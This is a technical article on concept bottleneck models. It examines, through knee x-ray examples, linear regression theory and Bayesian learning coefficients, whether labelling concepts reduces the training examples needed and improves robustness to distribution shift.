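# Does concept supervision improve sample efficiency and robustness to distribution shift?

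## Predicting through labelled concepts, and what this is said to improve

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates a short list of properties people have named in advance, called concepts, and then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. Training one requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the answer, which is called concept supervision. Most researchers value these models because a person can read and correct the concept estimates. Advocates also say that learning the concepts should improve accuracy, because the model should need fewer examples and rely less on coincidences in its training data.

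The running example is grading knee arthritis from x-rays. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 36,369 observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, each covering one knee of one patient at one visit. The input x is the x-ray. The label y is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the usual measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 3 in their version. The concepts c are ten scores that radiologists also record: four for bone spurs, four for sclerosis (hardening of the bone) and two for narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these same signs to decide the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the label, which makes the knee an unusually favourable case for predicting through concepts.

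### The model and its rivals

The concept predictor, g, maps the x-ray to ten estimated scores, and the label predictor, f, maps these scores to a grade. The whole model is f(g(x)), and once trained it needs only the x-ray. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting the two parts. Below, i indexes the training examples, $\hat c_i=g(x_i)$ are the scores g predicts for example i, $L_Y$ penalises errors on the label, and $L_C$ penalises errors on the concepts.

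- Independent training fits f on the radiologists' own scores and fits g separately: $\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i),y_i)$ and $\min_g \sum_i L_C(\hat c_i,c_i)$.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f on what it predicts: $\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat c_i),y_i)$.
- Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum: $\min_{f,g} \sum_i [\lambda L_C(\hat c_i,c_i)+L_Y(f(\hat c_i),y_i)]$.

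The weight λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the grade. Independent training fits f only to true scores, but at test time f must work with g's estimates. Sequential and joint training let f adapt to the mistakes g tends to make, but they also allow leakage, in which a predicted concept value carries information beyond the concept it stands for.

The obvious baseline for a CBM is the standard model, which learns to predict y from x without concept labels. The multitask model is a more informative baseline because it trains on the same labels as the CBM. It predicts the concepts and the grade side by side from shared internal features, so changing its estimate of a bone spur does not change the grade. A CBM with a side channel, an extra path from x to y that bypasses the concepts, falls between the CBM and the multitask model.

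Researchers were predicting through labelled concepts before such systems were called concept bottleneck models (CBMs). In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used human-chosen attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. Attributes were attractive for recognising classes with few or no training pictures, since a new animal may share features such as stripes with a familiar one. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these systems, and attribute bottlenecks were then confined to settings with very little data. They reappeared around 2018 in specialised systems, such as those for retinal disease, and in 2020 Koh and colleagues showed that resizing one layer and adding a concept loss could turn an ordinary network into a CBM. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, counts two papers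 from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

### What "fewer examples" means

Sample efficiency is about how many training examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Raw error is an awkward yardstick for it, because part of the error is beyond any model's reach. Two radiologists sometimes grade the same knee differently, and no amount of data will predict which way they differ. Excess error removes that part. It is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor, which for squared error reads

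$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x])^2].$$

The first claim is that a model trained on n triples (x, c, y) has lower excess error than a standard model trained on n pairs (x, y) from the same distribution. Equivalently, it reaches a given excess error with fewer examples.

This counts examples but ignores the cost of labelling them. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that annotating m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. A knee with ten concept scores and a grade has eleven labels, so a model that needed only a quarter of the knees would still need 2.75 times as many labels. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much examples and labels cost. Koh and colleagues argue that it can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new data point may mean an invasive procedure on a patient, but a doctor who already has the x-ray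 on screen can add a few scores cheaply.

### What "robust" means

The second claim is about distribution shift, where the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. The term covers at least three different changes, and there is no reason to expect a CBM to handle all of them equally well.

A new scanner may add noise or blur to the images even though the knees are the same. A bone spur still means the same thing and counts towards the grade as before. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, call this a low-level shift.

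The mix of cases may also change. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data as a mixture of groups, $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, and the test data as the same groups with different weights, $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$ (here the subscript g denotes a group, not the concept predictor). A group usually combines a label with an incidental attribute, such as severe arthritis and a particular hospital's scanner. Because nobody knows the future weights, the cautious approach is to prepare for the worst case, in which all the weight falls on the group where the model errs most. This is why worst-group accuracy is a popular measure.

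Spurious correlations belong to this family. An attribute a is spuriously correlated with the label y if, among training examples with the same relevant features, a is much more likely once y is known, and this link vanishes at test time. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists patient age, scanning position and the font of the text on the image as attributes that have tracked the diagnosis in chest x-ray training data.

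The third change is in the relation between concepts and label, so that the same concept scores go with a different grade. This could happen with the knee data because the Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of the concepts only for participants who had a knee at grade 2 or above, on the original scale of 0 to 4, at one or more visits. Grade 2 is the usual threshold for calling an x-ray arthritic. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. A clinic that scored every knee would presumably find small spurs on some low-grade knees where the training set has a zero, and a label predictor fitted to the zeros could grade those knees too high.

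The terms here are easy to confuse. In the general literature, "concept shift" means a change in y given x, and "concept" does not refer to named properties. Chen and Xia (2026) use the term this way in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Choi and colleagues use "concept-level shift" to mean a change in how often concepts occur, as when a picture's water background becomes land.

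The robustness claim is that a CBM makes fewer errors than a standard model trained on the same images when both are tested on data where a spurious correlation has broken. The comparison has to be of errors on the shifted data, because a model that was already poor can lose little under shift without being robust. After a test with birds on swapped backgrounds, Koh and colleagues made the claim on the condition that the concepts keep their relation to the label, and they expected no advantage from an arbitrary set of concepts. Choi and colleagues' results support stating this condition. Their concept-based classifiers, built on large pretrained image models, were not reliably more robust than classifiers that used the same models' features directly, and their performance fell further on the shift they illustrate for changed backgrounds.

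### Two places for an error to enter

A short inequality shows what such a condition has to contain. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the concept values by some distance moves the predicted grade by at most L times that distance. Add and subtract f(c), the grade that the label predictor would give if it saw the true concepts:

$$|f(g(x))-y| \le |f(g(x))-f(c)|+|f(c)-y| \le L\,\|g(x)-c\|+|f(c)-y|.$$

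The first step is the triangle inequality and the second is the definition of L. This holds for every single knee, so it also holds on average over any test distribution Q:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q|f(g(x))-y| \le L\,\mathbb{E}_Q\|g(x)-c\|+\mathbb{E}_Q|f(c)-y|.$$

In an invented example, f averages two scores, one for spurs and one for narrowing, and concept error is the sum of the absolute errors in the two scores, so L = 0.5. At the hospital that supplied the training data, g has a concept error of 0.2 and f(c) is off by 0.3 of a grade, so the average error is at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If a new scanner raises the concept error to 0.8, the bound rises to 0.7. If instead the scanner stays the same but the x-rays go to radiologists who grade half a point more severely, the second term can rise to 0.8 and the bound to 0.9. A perfect concept predictor would lower that bound by only 0.1.

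The first term can grow with the number of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues built a task in which a model checks Sudoku boards through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 hold, so f(c) equals y exactly and the second term is zero. If each detector errs independently 1% of the time, the model still rejects a valid board with probability 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, close to the inequality's upper bound of 27% with L = 1.

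More goes into the second term than its shape suggests. The concept set may be incomplete, so that two knees with identical scores deserve different grades for reasons visible only in the x-ray. The part of the true input-to-label function that the concepts cannot express is the misspecification, and it stays in the second term however good g becomes. The rest depends on the shift. Chen and Xia bound test error by training error plus a measure of how far the inputs have moved and a measure of how far the labels have changed at matched inputs. With true concepts in the place of inputs, and absolute error as the loss, their argument gives

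$$\mathbb{E}_Q|f(c)-y| \le \mathbb{E}_P|f(c)-y| + L\,S_C + S_{Y|C},$$

where P is the training distribution, $S_C$ is the cost of moving the training distribution of concepts onto the test distribution, and $S_{Y|C}$ is the average change in the label at matched concept values. A clinic with sicker patients raises $S_C$. Stricter radiologists raise $S_{Y|C}$.

So robustness is guaranteed only if the concept predictor is accurate on the shifted data and the relation between concepts and label is stable. The survey by Knab and colleagues similarly separates spurious correlations in the concept predictor, which may take grass as a sign of "outdoors", from those in the label predictor, which may rely on an accidental link between a concept and the label.

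The inequality is only an upper bound, and the two errors can cancel. If g always scores spurs one point too low, a sequentially trained f learns to add the point back, and the model does well as long as g keeps making the same error. Skirzyński and colleagues observed a similar effect in a CBM whose concept labels came from an automatic annotator. The CBM was right 71.9% of the time on its own predicted concepts, but 53.6% of the time after they replaced every prediction with the true value. The bound also doesn't apply to the standard model, so showing that a CBM is more robust requires a further argument that concept labels are less entangled with the spurious cue than the task label is.

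### Labels, bottleneck and choice of concepts

When a CBM beats a standard model, the improvement could come from the extra labels, from the bottleneck that forces all information through the concepts, or from a lucky choice of concepts. Papers often conflate these factors, though they can be varied separately. The multitask model uses the concept labels but has no bottleneck. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a branch of methods that keep a bottleneck but learn its concepts from the task alone, leaving people to work out what they mean. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) keeps the bottleneck size fixed and trains with all, a fifth or a tenth of the concept labels.

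In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, models had to tell 200 species apart. The standard model misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, and removing its narrow layer barely changed that (17.3%). The multitask model did best, at 16.2%, and the jointly trained CBM did worst, at 19.9%. On these figures, the labels helped a little, but forcing the prediction through them raised the error by more than the labels had lowered it. Comparing the CBM only with the standard model would have suggested that concept supervision doesn't help with classifying birds.

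The choice of concepts can outweigh both. In the knee data, Koh and colleagues started with 18 scores and dropped eight that were almost always absent, because including them made the grade predictions worse. Skirzyński and colleagues could study the choice more cleanly because they used drawings of fictional robots whose type follows from a rule they wrote. A CBM trained on the concepts in that rule was 84.5% accurate, compared with 77.6% for the same architecture given the concepts an annotator would have listed from the training pictures, and 88% for a black-box network. The annotator's list named six kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had a kind that was not on it.

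They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value, which removes the first term of the inequality and leaves the second. Accuracy rose to 92.0% with the rule's own concepts and to 85.7% with the annotator's. The gap between the two lists shrank only from 6.9 points to 6.3, so nearly all of it came from information the annotator's concepts did not capture, and better concept detection would not have closed it.

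## Sample complexity when the concepts determine the label

A CBM is most likely to reduce the number of training examples needed when the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label, because the bottleneck then discards nothing useful. Koh and colleagues calculated the reduction for this case using linear models simple enough to give exact formulas. In these models, fewer examples are needed because the concept labels give the model most of the information about the final label without the randomness that label adds, so there is less noise to average out.

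### Two regressions in place of one

The input X is a row of d independent, normally distributed numbers, each with variance $\sigma_X^2$. The k concepts and the label follow from it in two noisy linear steps:

$$C = XB+\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y = Cb+\varepsilon_2.$$

B holds the weights that turn inputs into concepts, and b holds the k weights that turn concepts into a label. The noise $\varepsilon_1$ has variance $\sigma_C^2$ in each concept, and $\varepsilon_2$ has variance $\sigma_Y^2$. To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues make b a unit vector and the columns of B mutually perpendicular unit vectors. In the knee example, X would be numerical features of the x-ray, C the ten scores, and Y the grade.

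The concept noise is the part of a concept that cannot be predicted from the input, and it affects the label. If a knee's spur score is higher than predicted from its x-ray features, its grade is higher too. An annotator's error, by contrast, would change the recorded score but not the grade.

Putting the two steps together gives $Y = XBb+\varepsilon_1 b+\varepsilon_2$. The best possible prediction is XBb, and no model can remove the remaining variance of $\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2$. The standard model estimates the d weights in Bb directly by least squares, which means choosing the weights with the smallest total squared error on the n training examples. Its excess error is

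$$\frac{d\,(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)}{n-d-1}.$$

The CBM in this analysis uses independent training. It estimates B from $n_1$ examples with inputs and concepts, and b from a separate set of $n_2$ examples with concepts and labels. It then multiplies the two estimates, and the error in the product splits into three parts:

$$\hat B\hat b-Bb = B(\hat b-b)+(\hat B-B)\,b+(\hat B-B)(\hat b-b).$$

The noise in the two datasets is independent, so the cross term between the parts averages to zero and their average squared sizes add.

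The error in $\hat b$ contributes

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_Y^2}{n_2-k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_C^2}.$$

Concept supervision lowers the error because label noise disturbs only k weights, compared with d in the standard model. The second fraction lowers the error a little further because b is fitted on true concepts, which vary more than the part of them that can be predicted from the input.

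The error in $\hat B$ contributes

$$\sigma_C^2\,\frac{d}{n_1-d-1}.$$

The formula has no factor of k, even though B has k × d weights, because the label depends only on the combination Bb, and the noise in that combination has variance $\sigma_C^2$ when b has length 1. Except for the missing $\sigma_Y^2$, this is the standard model's formula. In effect, the CBM uses a small regression to learn how to compute Cb, then fits the same d weights to Cb, which is a less noisy label.

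The last part, in which the two errors multiply, contributes

$$\sigma_Y^2\,\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_C^2}\,\frac{k}{n_2-k-1}\,\frac{d}{n_1-d-1}.$$

Koh and colleagues omit the k from this term's numerator, which looks like a mistake. Their derivation takes the average of $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_1^\top$ to be $\sigma_C^2$ times the identity matrix, but $\varepsilon_1$ has one column per concept, so the average is $k\sigma_C^2$ times the identity.

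The paper's conclusion about large samples still holds, because this term shrinks like 1/n² and the others like 1/n. But with little data and many concepts, the missing factor can reverse the comparison. For example, with d = k = 500, 600 examples in each stage, $\sigma_X^2=\sigma_Y^2=1$ and $\sigma_C^2=0.1$, the standard model's excess error is 5.56. The CBM's is 5.10 by the printed formula and 7.42 by the corrected one. When k is at most d, the CBM has the lower error under the corrected formula as long as each stage has more than 2k + 1 examples and at least the d + 2 that the formulas require.

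### The limiting ratio and what it costs in labels

Let s be the share of the total noise that enters at the concepts, $s=\sigma_C^2/(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)$. With $n_1=n_2=n$, as n grows, the CBM's excess error divided by the standard model's tends to

$$s+(1-s)\,\frac{k}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_C^2}\;\le\;s+(1-s)\,\frac{k}{d}.$$

The ratio is smaller when there are few concepts relative to inputs, but it never falls below s. Both models have to learn d weights from data with concept noise, which concept labels do not reduce. If half of the total noise enters at the concepts, a CBM can at best halve the excess error, even with a single concept.

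The bound never exceeds 1 when k is at most d, so concept supervision does no harm in large samples if the model is well specified. This means that both steps are linear and the input affects the label only through the concepts. If the concepts left out some of the input's information about the label, the CBM would keep a fixed error however much data it had, while the standard model's excess error would still shrink to zero.

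The saving depends heavily on how the noise is split between the concepts and the label. With d = 500 inputs, k = 10 concepts, $\sigma_Y^2=1$ and $\sigma_C^2=0.1$, s is 1/11 and the bound is 0.109. Swapping the two noise levels raises s to 10/11 and the bound to 0.911.

The finite-sample formulas convert these ratios into numbers of examples. Let $\sigma_X^2=1$ and n = 1,000 in each stage. With clean concepts and a noisy label, the CBM's excess error is about 0.110, while that of a standard model trained on 1,000 examples is 1.10. The standard model needs about 5,500 examples to reach 0.110. In the swapped case, it needs about 1,050 to match the CBM's error.

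Although the CBM needs fewer examples than the standard model, it needs more labels, even when the concepts are clean. The standard model needs 5,500 labels, one for each example. If the CBM can use the same 1,000 examples for both stages, it needs 10,000 concept labels and 1,000 task labels, twice as many in total. Reusing the examples leaves the leading terms of the error unchanged, but Koh and colleagues analyse a slightly different setup, in which the two stages use separate data. Both stages need concept values, so the total rises to 21,000 labels.

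More data would narrow the gap but not close it. With clean concepts, the ratio can't fall below one eleventh, and each of the CBM's training examples has eleven labels. So in the large-sample limit, a CBM with ten concepts needs at least as many labels as the standard model, however large d is.

The formulas also require more than d + 1 examples for both models, because the CBM still fits d weights for every concept. The analysis therefore doesn't cover datasets with fewer examples than input features, where people most hope concepts will help.

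### A Bayesian result that seems to disagree

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study Bayesian prediction, which averages over all settings of a model's weights, counting more heavily those that better fit the data and the prior assumptions. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. When the number of training examples n is large, the expected error is about λ/n, where λ is a constant called the learning coefficient, so doubling λ doubles the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

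In a "regular" statistical model, each setting of the weights describes a different distribution, and λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are usually not regular. Hayashi and Sawada's three-layer linear network predicts y = ABx, where B maps N inputs to K hidden units and A maps those to M outputs. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the predictions unchanged. Because so many settings describe the same function, the model is "singular", and its λ can be far below half the number of weights.

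Observing the concepts removes this freedom. If the hidden units must match concept labels, with c equal to Bx plus noise, then only one B is correct, and this in turn fixes A. The model becomes regular, so λ is half its number of weights:

$$\lambda_{\text{CBM}}=\frac{K(M+N)}{2}.$$

The argument works only if the K concepts are linearly independent functions of the input. If one were a weighted sum of the others, several choices of A would give the same predictions. The result extends to classification, where M − 1 replaces M.

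With N = 100 inputs, K = 10 concepts and M = 1 output, the CBM has λ = 505. A standard network of the same shape has λ = 50 if the true map from input to label is nonzero, because that map amounts to 100 weights, and λ = 5 if the map is zero. Taken at face value, these figures mean the CBM would need about ten times as many examples as the standard network when the map is nonzero.

But the CBM's 505 covers error in the label and all ten concepts, while the standard network's 50 covers error in the label alone. Of the 505, 500 corresponds to the thousand weights in B and 5 to the ten weights in A. Most of the 505 doesn't matter to a user who only wants the grade.

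The fair comparison is on the label alone, and it follows from the same model. The label depends on the input through N combined weights. In K directions, those spanned by the concepts' own weights, concept labels give no help, because only task labels show how much each concept counts. In the other N − K directions, concept labels and task labels both provide evidence, in proportion to how little noise they have. Adding this up for one output, with label weights of length 1, gives a label-only coefficient of

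$$\lambda_{\text{label}}=\frac{N}{2}\Bigl(s+(1-s)\,\frac{K}{N}\Bigr).$$

As before, s is the concepts' share of the noise. The factor in brackets is Koh and colleagues' upper bound, with N and K in place of d and k. It is reassuring that the two results agree, because their assumptions differ. In Hayashi and Sawada's model, the label depends on Bx and not on the noisy c, so concept noise acts like annotation error. The label-only coefficient is 27.5 with equal noise in concepts and label, and 9.1 with a tenth of the noise in the concepts, and it never exceeds the standard network's 50.

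| Model (N = 100, K = 10, M = 1) | Error counted | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, nonzero true map | label | 50 |
| CBM | label and concepts | 505 |
| Multitask, 10 hidden units | label and concepts | 505 |
| Multitask, 11 hidden units | label and concepts | 505.5 |
| CBM, equal noise | label | 27.5 |
| CBM, a tenth of the noise in the concepts | label | 9.1 |

*Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2024) cites the 2023 result as showing that the bottleneck worsens generalisation, and proves a smaller upper bound on the error for networks with only some concepts labelled. The first claim overstates the 2023 result if it refers to label error in the well-specified case.

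### What multitask training changes

Hayashi and Sawada find that a multitask network, whose label and concepts share one hidden layer, stays singular and that its λ follows the standard network's formula with M + K outputs in place of M. In this sense multitask training "changes little", but λ itself rises from 50 to 505 when the hidden layer has ten units, because the multitask error also counts the concepts.

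The network ties with the CBM because its ten hidden units must reproduce ten independent concepts. The units therefore represent the concepts in different coordinates, and the label can only be a weighted sum of them, as in the CBM. The formulas give the same tie for any number of inputs and outputs, provided the concepts are independent and the hidden layer has exactly K units.

An eleventh unit gives the label room for its own pathway. In the Bayesian analysis, this barely reduces the benefit of concept labels, and λ rises only to 505.5. Under plain least squares the benefit disappears, because each output can now have its own set of weights, and the best weights for the label are those the standard model would have found without concept labels. So whether concept labels help a multitask model depends on how narrow the shared layer is, or on whether the fitting method favours shared structure.

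Deep networks are trained by neither method, so we can't tell from the theory which case they resemble. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues' multitask model had a root mean squared error of 0.425 grades, compared with 0.441 for the standard model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint CBMs. The gap between the multitask model and the CBMs is within the spread across random seeds. Most of the improvement on this task could therefore come from the extra labels, and little or none from the bottleneck.

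### Beyond linear models

*Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (2021) extends the linear analysis to measurements taken between the input and the outcome and available only during training. Its method fits each step of the sequence in turn. In a linear model with Gaussian noise that is equally large in every direction, this does at least as well on average as least squares fitted directly from the first input to the outcome with the same number of examples. The result holds at finite sample sizes, without the loss at small n that appears in the corrected formula for independent training.

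*Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (2022) applies the idea to fixed nonlinear features of the data. The staged method is never worse than least squares when there are more examples than features, and with fewer examples the two are identical. This equality, which would rule out any gain from very little data, depends on each intermediate step having as many features as the first. Every stage can then fit its training data perfectly, and the intermediate values cancel out. In a CBM, ten concepts can't fit a thousand arbitrary labels, so the values don't cancel out and some averaging of label noise remains.

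More general results have come from research on language models, where the intermediate labels are the written steps of a "chain of thought" leading to an answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, consider any class of functions that map an input x to both an answer y and an intermediate output z. They don't discuss CBMs, but nothing in the definitions prevents z from being a list of concepts. Training then has to rule out every candidate function h whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. How fast it can do so depends on

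$$I(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h:\ \text{answer error}>\varepsilon}\;-\log\Pr[\,h\text{ matches the truth on both }y\text{ and }z\,].$$

For a finite class $\mathcal H$, $(\log|\mathcal H|+\log(1/\delta))/I(\varepsilon)$ examples are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. With answers alone, the bound has ε in place of I(ε). Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, intermediate labels can't make this guarantee worse when some function in the class fits them perfectly. The gain is large if a function that is wrong about few answers is usually wrong about many intermediate steps. There is no gain if the class lets the two outputs vary freely, as in a multitask model whose outputs share nothing.

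For a CBM, the class normally includes pairs with a perfect concept predictor and a slightly wrong label predictor. These pairs can't be ruled out using concept labels, so by definition I(ε) is roughly ε and the formula shows no gain. Counting the candidates more carefully recovers the saving, because few of them are of this kind.

Suppose there are $2^{10}$ candidate label predictors and $2^{90}$ candidate concept predictors, and we want at most 1% label error with 95% confidence. With task labels alone, the formula gives about 7,200 examples. If concept labels are added and every wrong concept predictor errs on at least a fifth of the images, about 330 examples eliminate all the wrong concept predictors. The remaining wrong candidates differ from the truth only in the label predictor. There are at most $2^{10}$ of them, so about 1,060 examples are enough. The more informative concept labels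 narrow down the large class, so the task labels are needed only to choose within the small one, much as in the linear model.

Most of this saving depends on the assumption about wrong concept predictors. A network can also be wrong about a concept on just the 1% of images where that concept changes the grade. Concept labels then reveal the mistake no more often than task labels do.

The guarantee also disappears when no candidate fits the concept labels. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class of functions that can match every answer but always gets the intermediate output wrong. Choosing the function with the lowest joint error then provides no guarantee, while learning from the answers alone would have worked. They also prove lower bounds, including one for noisy intermediate labels. In simulations with simple automata and repeated threshold rules, the measured reduction in samples needed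 was close to their predictions.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies how the saving grows with the length of the chain. In its setting, a system applies a fixed but unknown rule T times, each time adding one binary symbol to its input. If the learner sees every symbol, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on T, provided the class of rules has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class is). If it sees only the last symbol, the number can grow with T at almost any rate from constant to linear. A CBM doesn't fit this setting well, because it has one intermediate stage and its two stages apply different functions. It therefore has no long chain over which concept labels could reduce the number of examples needed.

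There is also a ceiling on what intermediate labels can save. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that, for M steps and error ε,

$$m_{\text{answers only}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\bigl(1+m_{\text{all steps}}(\varepsilon/24)\bigr),$$

where m is the number of examples needed. Intermediate labels can therefore reduce the requirement, but they can't make a problem learnable that no amount of answer-only data would solve. The ceiling is very loose in practice. With two steps and a 5% error target, the factor in front is already 1,600. The proof also works by enumerating candidate predictors and testing them on fresh data, which could take an impractical amount of computing.

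Some recent theory compares one kind of CBM with another. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives a tighter error bound for CBMs trained to keep less information about the input in their concepts than ordinary CBMs do. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* argues that constraining a CBM shrinks the set of functions it can represent and so can tighten the bound on its test error, but acknowledges that accuracy may not improve, because the constraint may also make the data harder to fit. Neither result shows that a CBM needs fewer examples than a standard model, and a tighter upper bound need not mean a lower error.

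None of these theorems covers deep CBMs as people train them in practice. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network, which can fit its training data in many ways. A proof would have to show that concept labels make training favor the fits with lower label error, and would have to account for what the network had learned in pretraining. The linear theorem covers only independent training, whose error on the knee data, 0.435 ± 0.024, was indistinguishable from the standard model's 0.441. It doesn't apply to sequential or joint training, which did better. Hayashi and Sawada's analysis covers joint training, but only in a three-layer linear network, and leaves sequential training and nonlinear networks as open problems.

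## The cost of missing and noisy concepts

The savings in the linear analysis depend on the concepts capturing everything in the x-ray that is relevant to the grade. If the radiologists' list leaves out a visible sign of arthritis, a CBM built on it has a permanent error, called bias, that more data won't remove. It may still beat a standard model on a small dataset, because it has fewer weights to estimate and therefore lower variance, the error that comes from estimating weights on limited data.

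A linear example puts numbers on the exchange. Let x hold d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, and let the grade be a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². The model already knows how to compute k concept scores, each a fixed weighted sum of the features, so it only has to fit the label predictor. Split the true weights into a part that the concepts can reproduce and a remainder perpendicular to it. The squared length of the remainder is ε, which measures the misspecification. With n training examples and least squares, the excess errors are

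$$\text{standard: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1},\qquad\quad \text{bottleneck: }\ \varepsilon+\frac{(\sigma^2+\varepsilon)\,k}{n-k-1}.$$

The standalone ε term is the bias. ε also appears beside σ² because the omitted part of the grade acts as extra noise for the label predictor. For example, with d = 512, k = 50, σ² = 0.1, true weights of squared length 1, and ε = 0.1, the bottleneck's excess error at 600 examples is 0.12 and the standard model's is 0.59. The two errors are equal at about 975 examples, and by 5,000 the bottleneck's is about nine times the standard model's.

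### A theorem for fewer examples than features

The standard model's formula fails when there are fewer examples than features. *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) addresses that case. It is meant for CBMs built on CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and texts in one shared space of several hundred dimensions. The input x is an image's position in that space, and a concept is a direction in it, found by feeding in a phrase such as "floppy ears", so no images need concept labels. The theorem therefore measures what a model gains from knowing in advance which directions matter, and does not count the data needed to learn a concept predictor.

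The setting has no label noise. The label is exactly a weighted sum of the d coordinates, and the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. With n < d examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the baseline picks the set with the smallest squared length. The examples reveal the true weights along n random directions, and the baseline puts zero everywhere else. On average it misses a share 1 − n/d of the squared length, so its risk (expected squared error on a new input) is

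$$R_{\text{base}}=\Bigl(1-\frac nd\Bigr)\|\omega_*\|^2,$$

where $\omega_*$ is the vector of true weights. Theorem 1 gives the risk of the concept model as

$$R_{\text{concept}}=\Bigl(1-\frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\Bigr)R_{\text{base}}+n\Bigl(\frac1d+\frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\Bigr)\varepsilon.$$

The $R_{\text{base}}$ term reflects the gain from the bottleneck. Its factor is below 1 whenever k < d and is smallest when there are few concepts. The ε term is the error added by an incomplete concept set, and it grows with n and reaches ε at n = d. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that a complete concept set always beats the baseline in this setting, and that the best set is the smallest one that keeps ε low.

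### The model that the proof describes

The proof analyses a different model from the one a reader would naturally expect, which computes k concept scores and then fits k weights to them. With X as the training inputs, C as the concept directions and Y as the labels, fitting weights to the concept scores CX by least squares gives $Y(CX)^\dagger$, where † marks the pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that have none. The proof replaces $(CX)^\dagger$ with $X^\dagger C^\dagger$, a step that is valid for ordinary inverses but usually fails for pseudoinverses of matrices with these shapes.

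After the replacement, the model's weights on the input are $YX^\dagger C^\dagger C$. The factor $YX^\dagger$ is the baseline's solution, and $C^\dagger C$ projects it onto the span of the concepts. A direct calculation for this projected model gives exactly the printed formula.

A two-feature example shows how much the two procedures can differ. Suppose the only concept is the first feature, and the grade equals that feature. The training set is a single knee with features (1, 1) and grade 1. The baseline gives each feature a weight of ½. Projecting this onto the concept leaves a weight of ½ on the first feature, but refitting on the concept score gives the correct weight of 1.

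For Gaussian inputs and more than k + 1 examples, the risk of the refitted model is the bottleneck formula above with σ² = 0:

$$R_{\text{refit}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}.$$

With d = 512, k = 50, ε = 0.1 and true weights of squared length 1, the three risks are as follows.

| Training examples | Baseline | Projected (Theorem 1) | Refitted on concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
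| 300 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 455 | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.112 |
| 512 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

At 100 examples, the bottleneck reduces the risk by about an eighth according to the theorem, whereas refitting reduces it by three quarters. The difference is larger with a complete concept set, where the formula gives 0.66 but the refitted model makes no error, because 100 exact equations determine 50 weights.

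The refitted model stops beating the baseline near n = 455, because its risk can't fall below 0.1 while the baseline's keeps falling to zero. The projected model stops beating the baseline at nearly the same point, around n = 448. So in this example the theorem is roughly right about when a bottleneck stops helping, but badly wrong about how much it helps before then. The crossover comes early because there is no label noise. In the opening example, noise of variance 0.1 moved it from 455 to 975.

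Refitting can also do worse than the formula predicts. When the number of examples is close to the number of concepts, the fitted weights become unstable because they also fit whatever the concepts leave out. If the concept directions are perpendicular, the refitted model is worse than the baseline between about 43 and 57 examples, and its expected error is infinite at exactly 50, where the theorem gives only 0.84. A penalty on large weights, a common addition in practice, would remove this spike in error.

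This matters for the paper's own evidence, because its experiments fit a linear layer to the concept scores, and Theorem 1 doesn't describe that refitted model. The advice about concept sets still applies to the refitted model, though. By its risk formula, adding a concept lowers the risk only if the concept captures more than a fraction 1/(n − k − 1) of the remaining ε. With 50 concepts, that threshold is about 2% at 100 examples and 0.1% at 1,000. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar likewise recommend discarding marginal concepts more aggressively when data are scarce. Their selection procedure has a language model propose concepts one at a time, and keeps a concept only if its scores vary across images and it lowers the cross-validation error.

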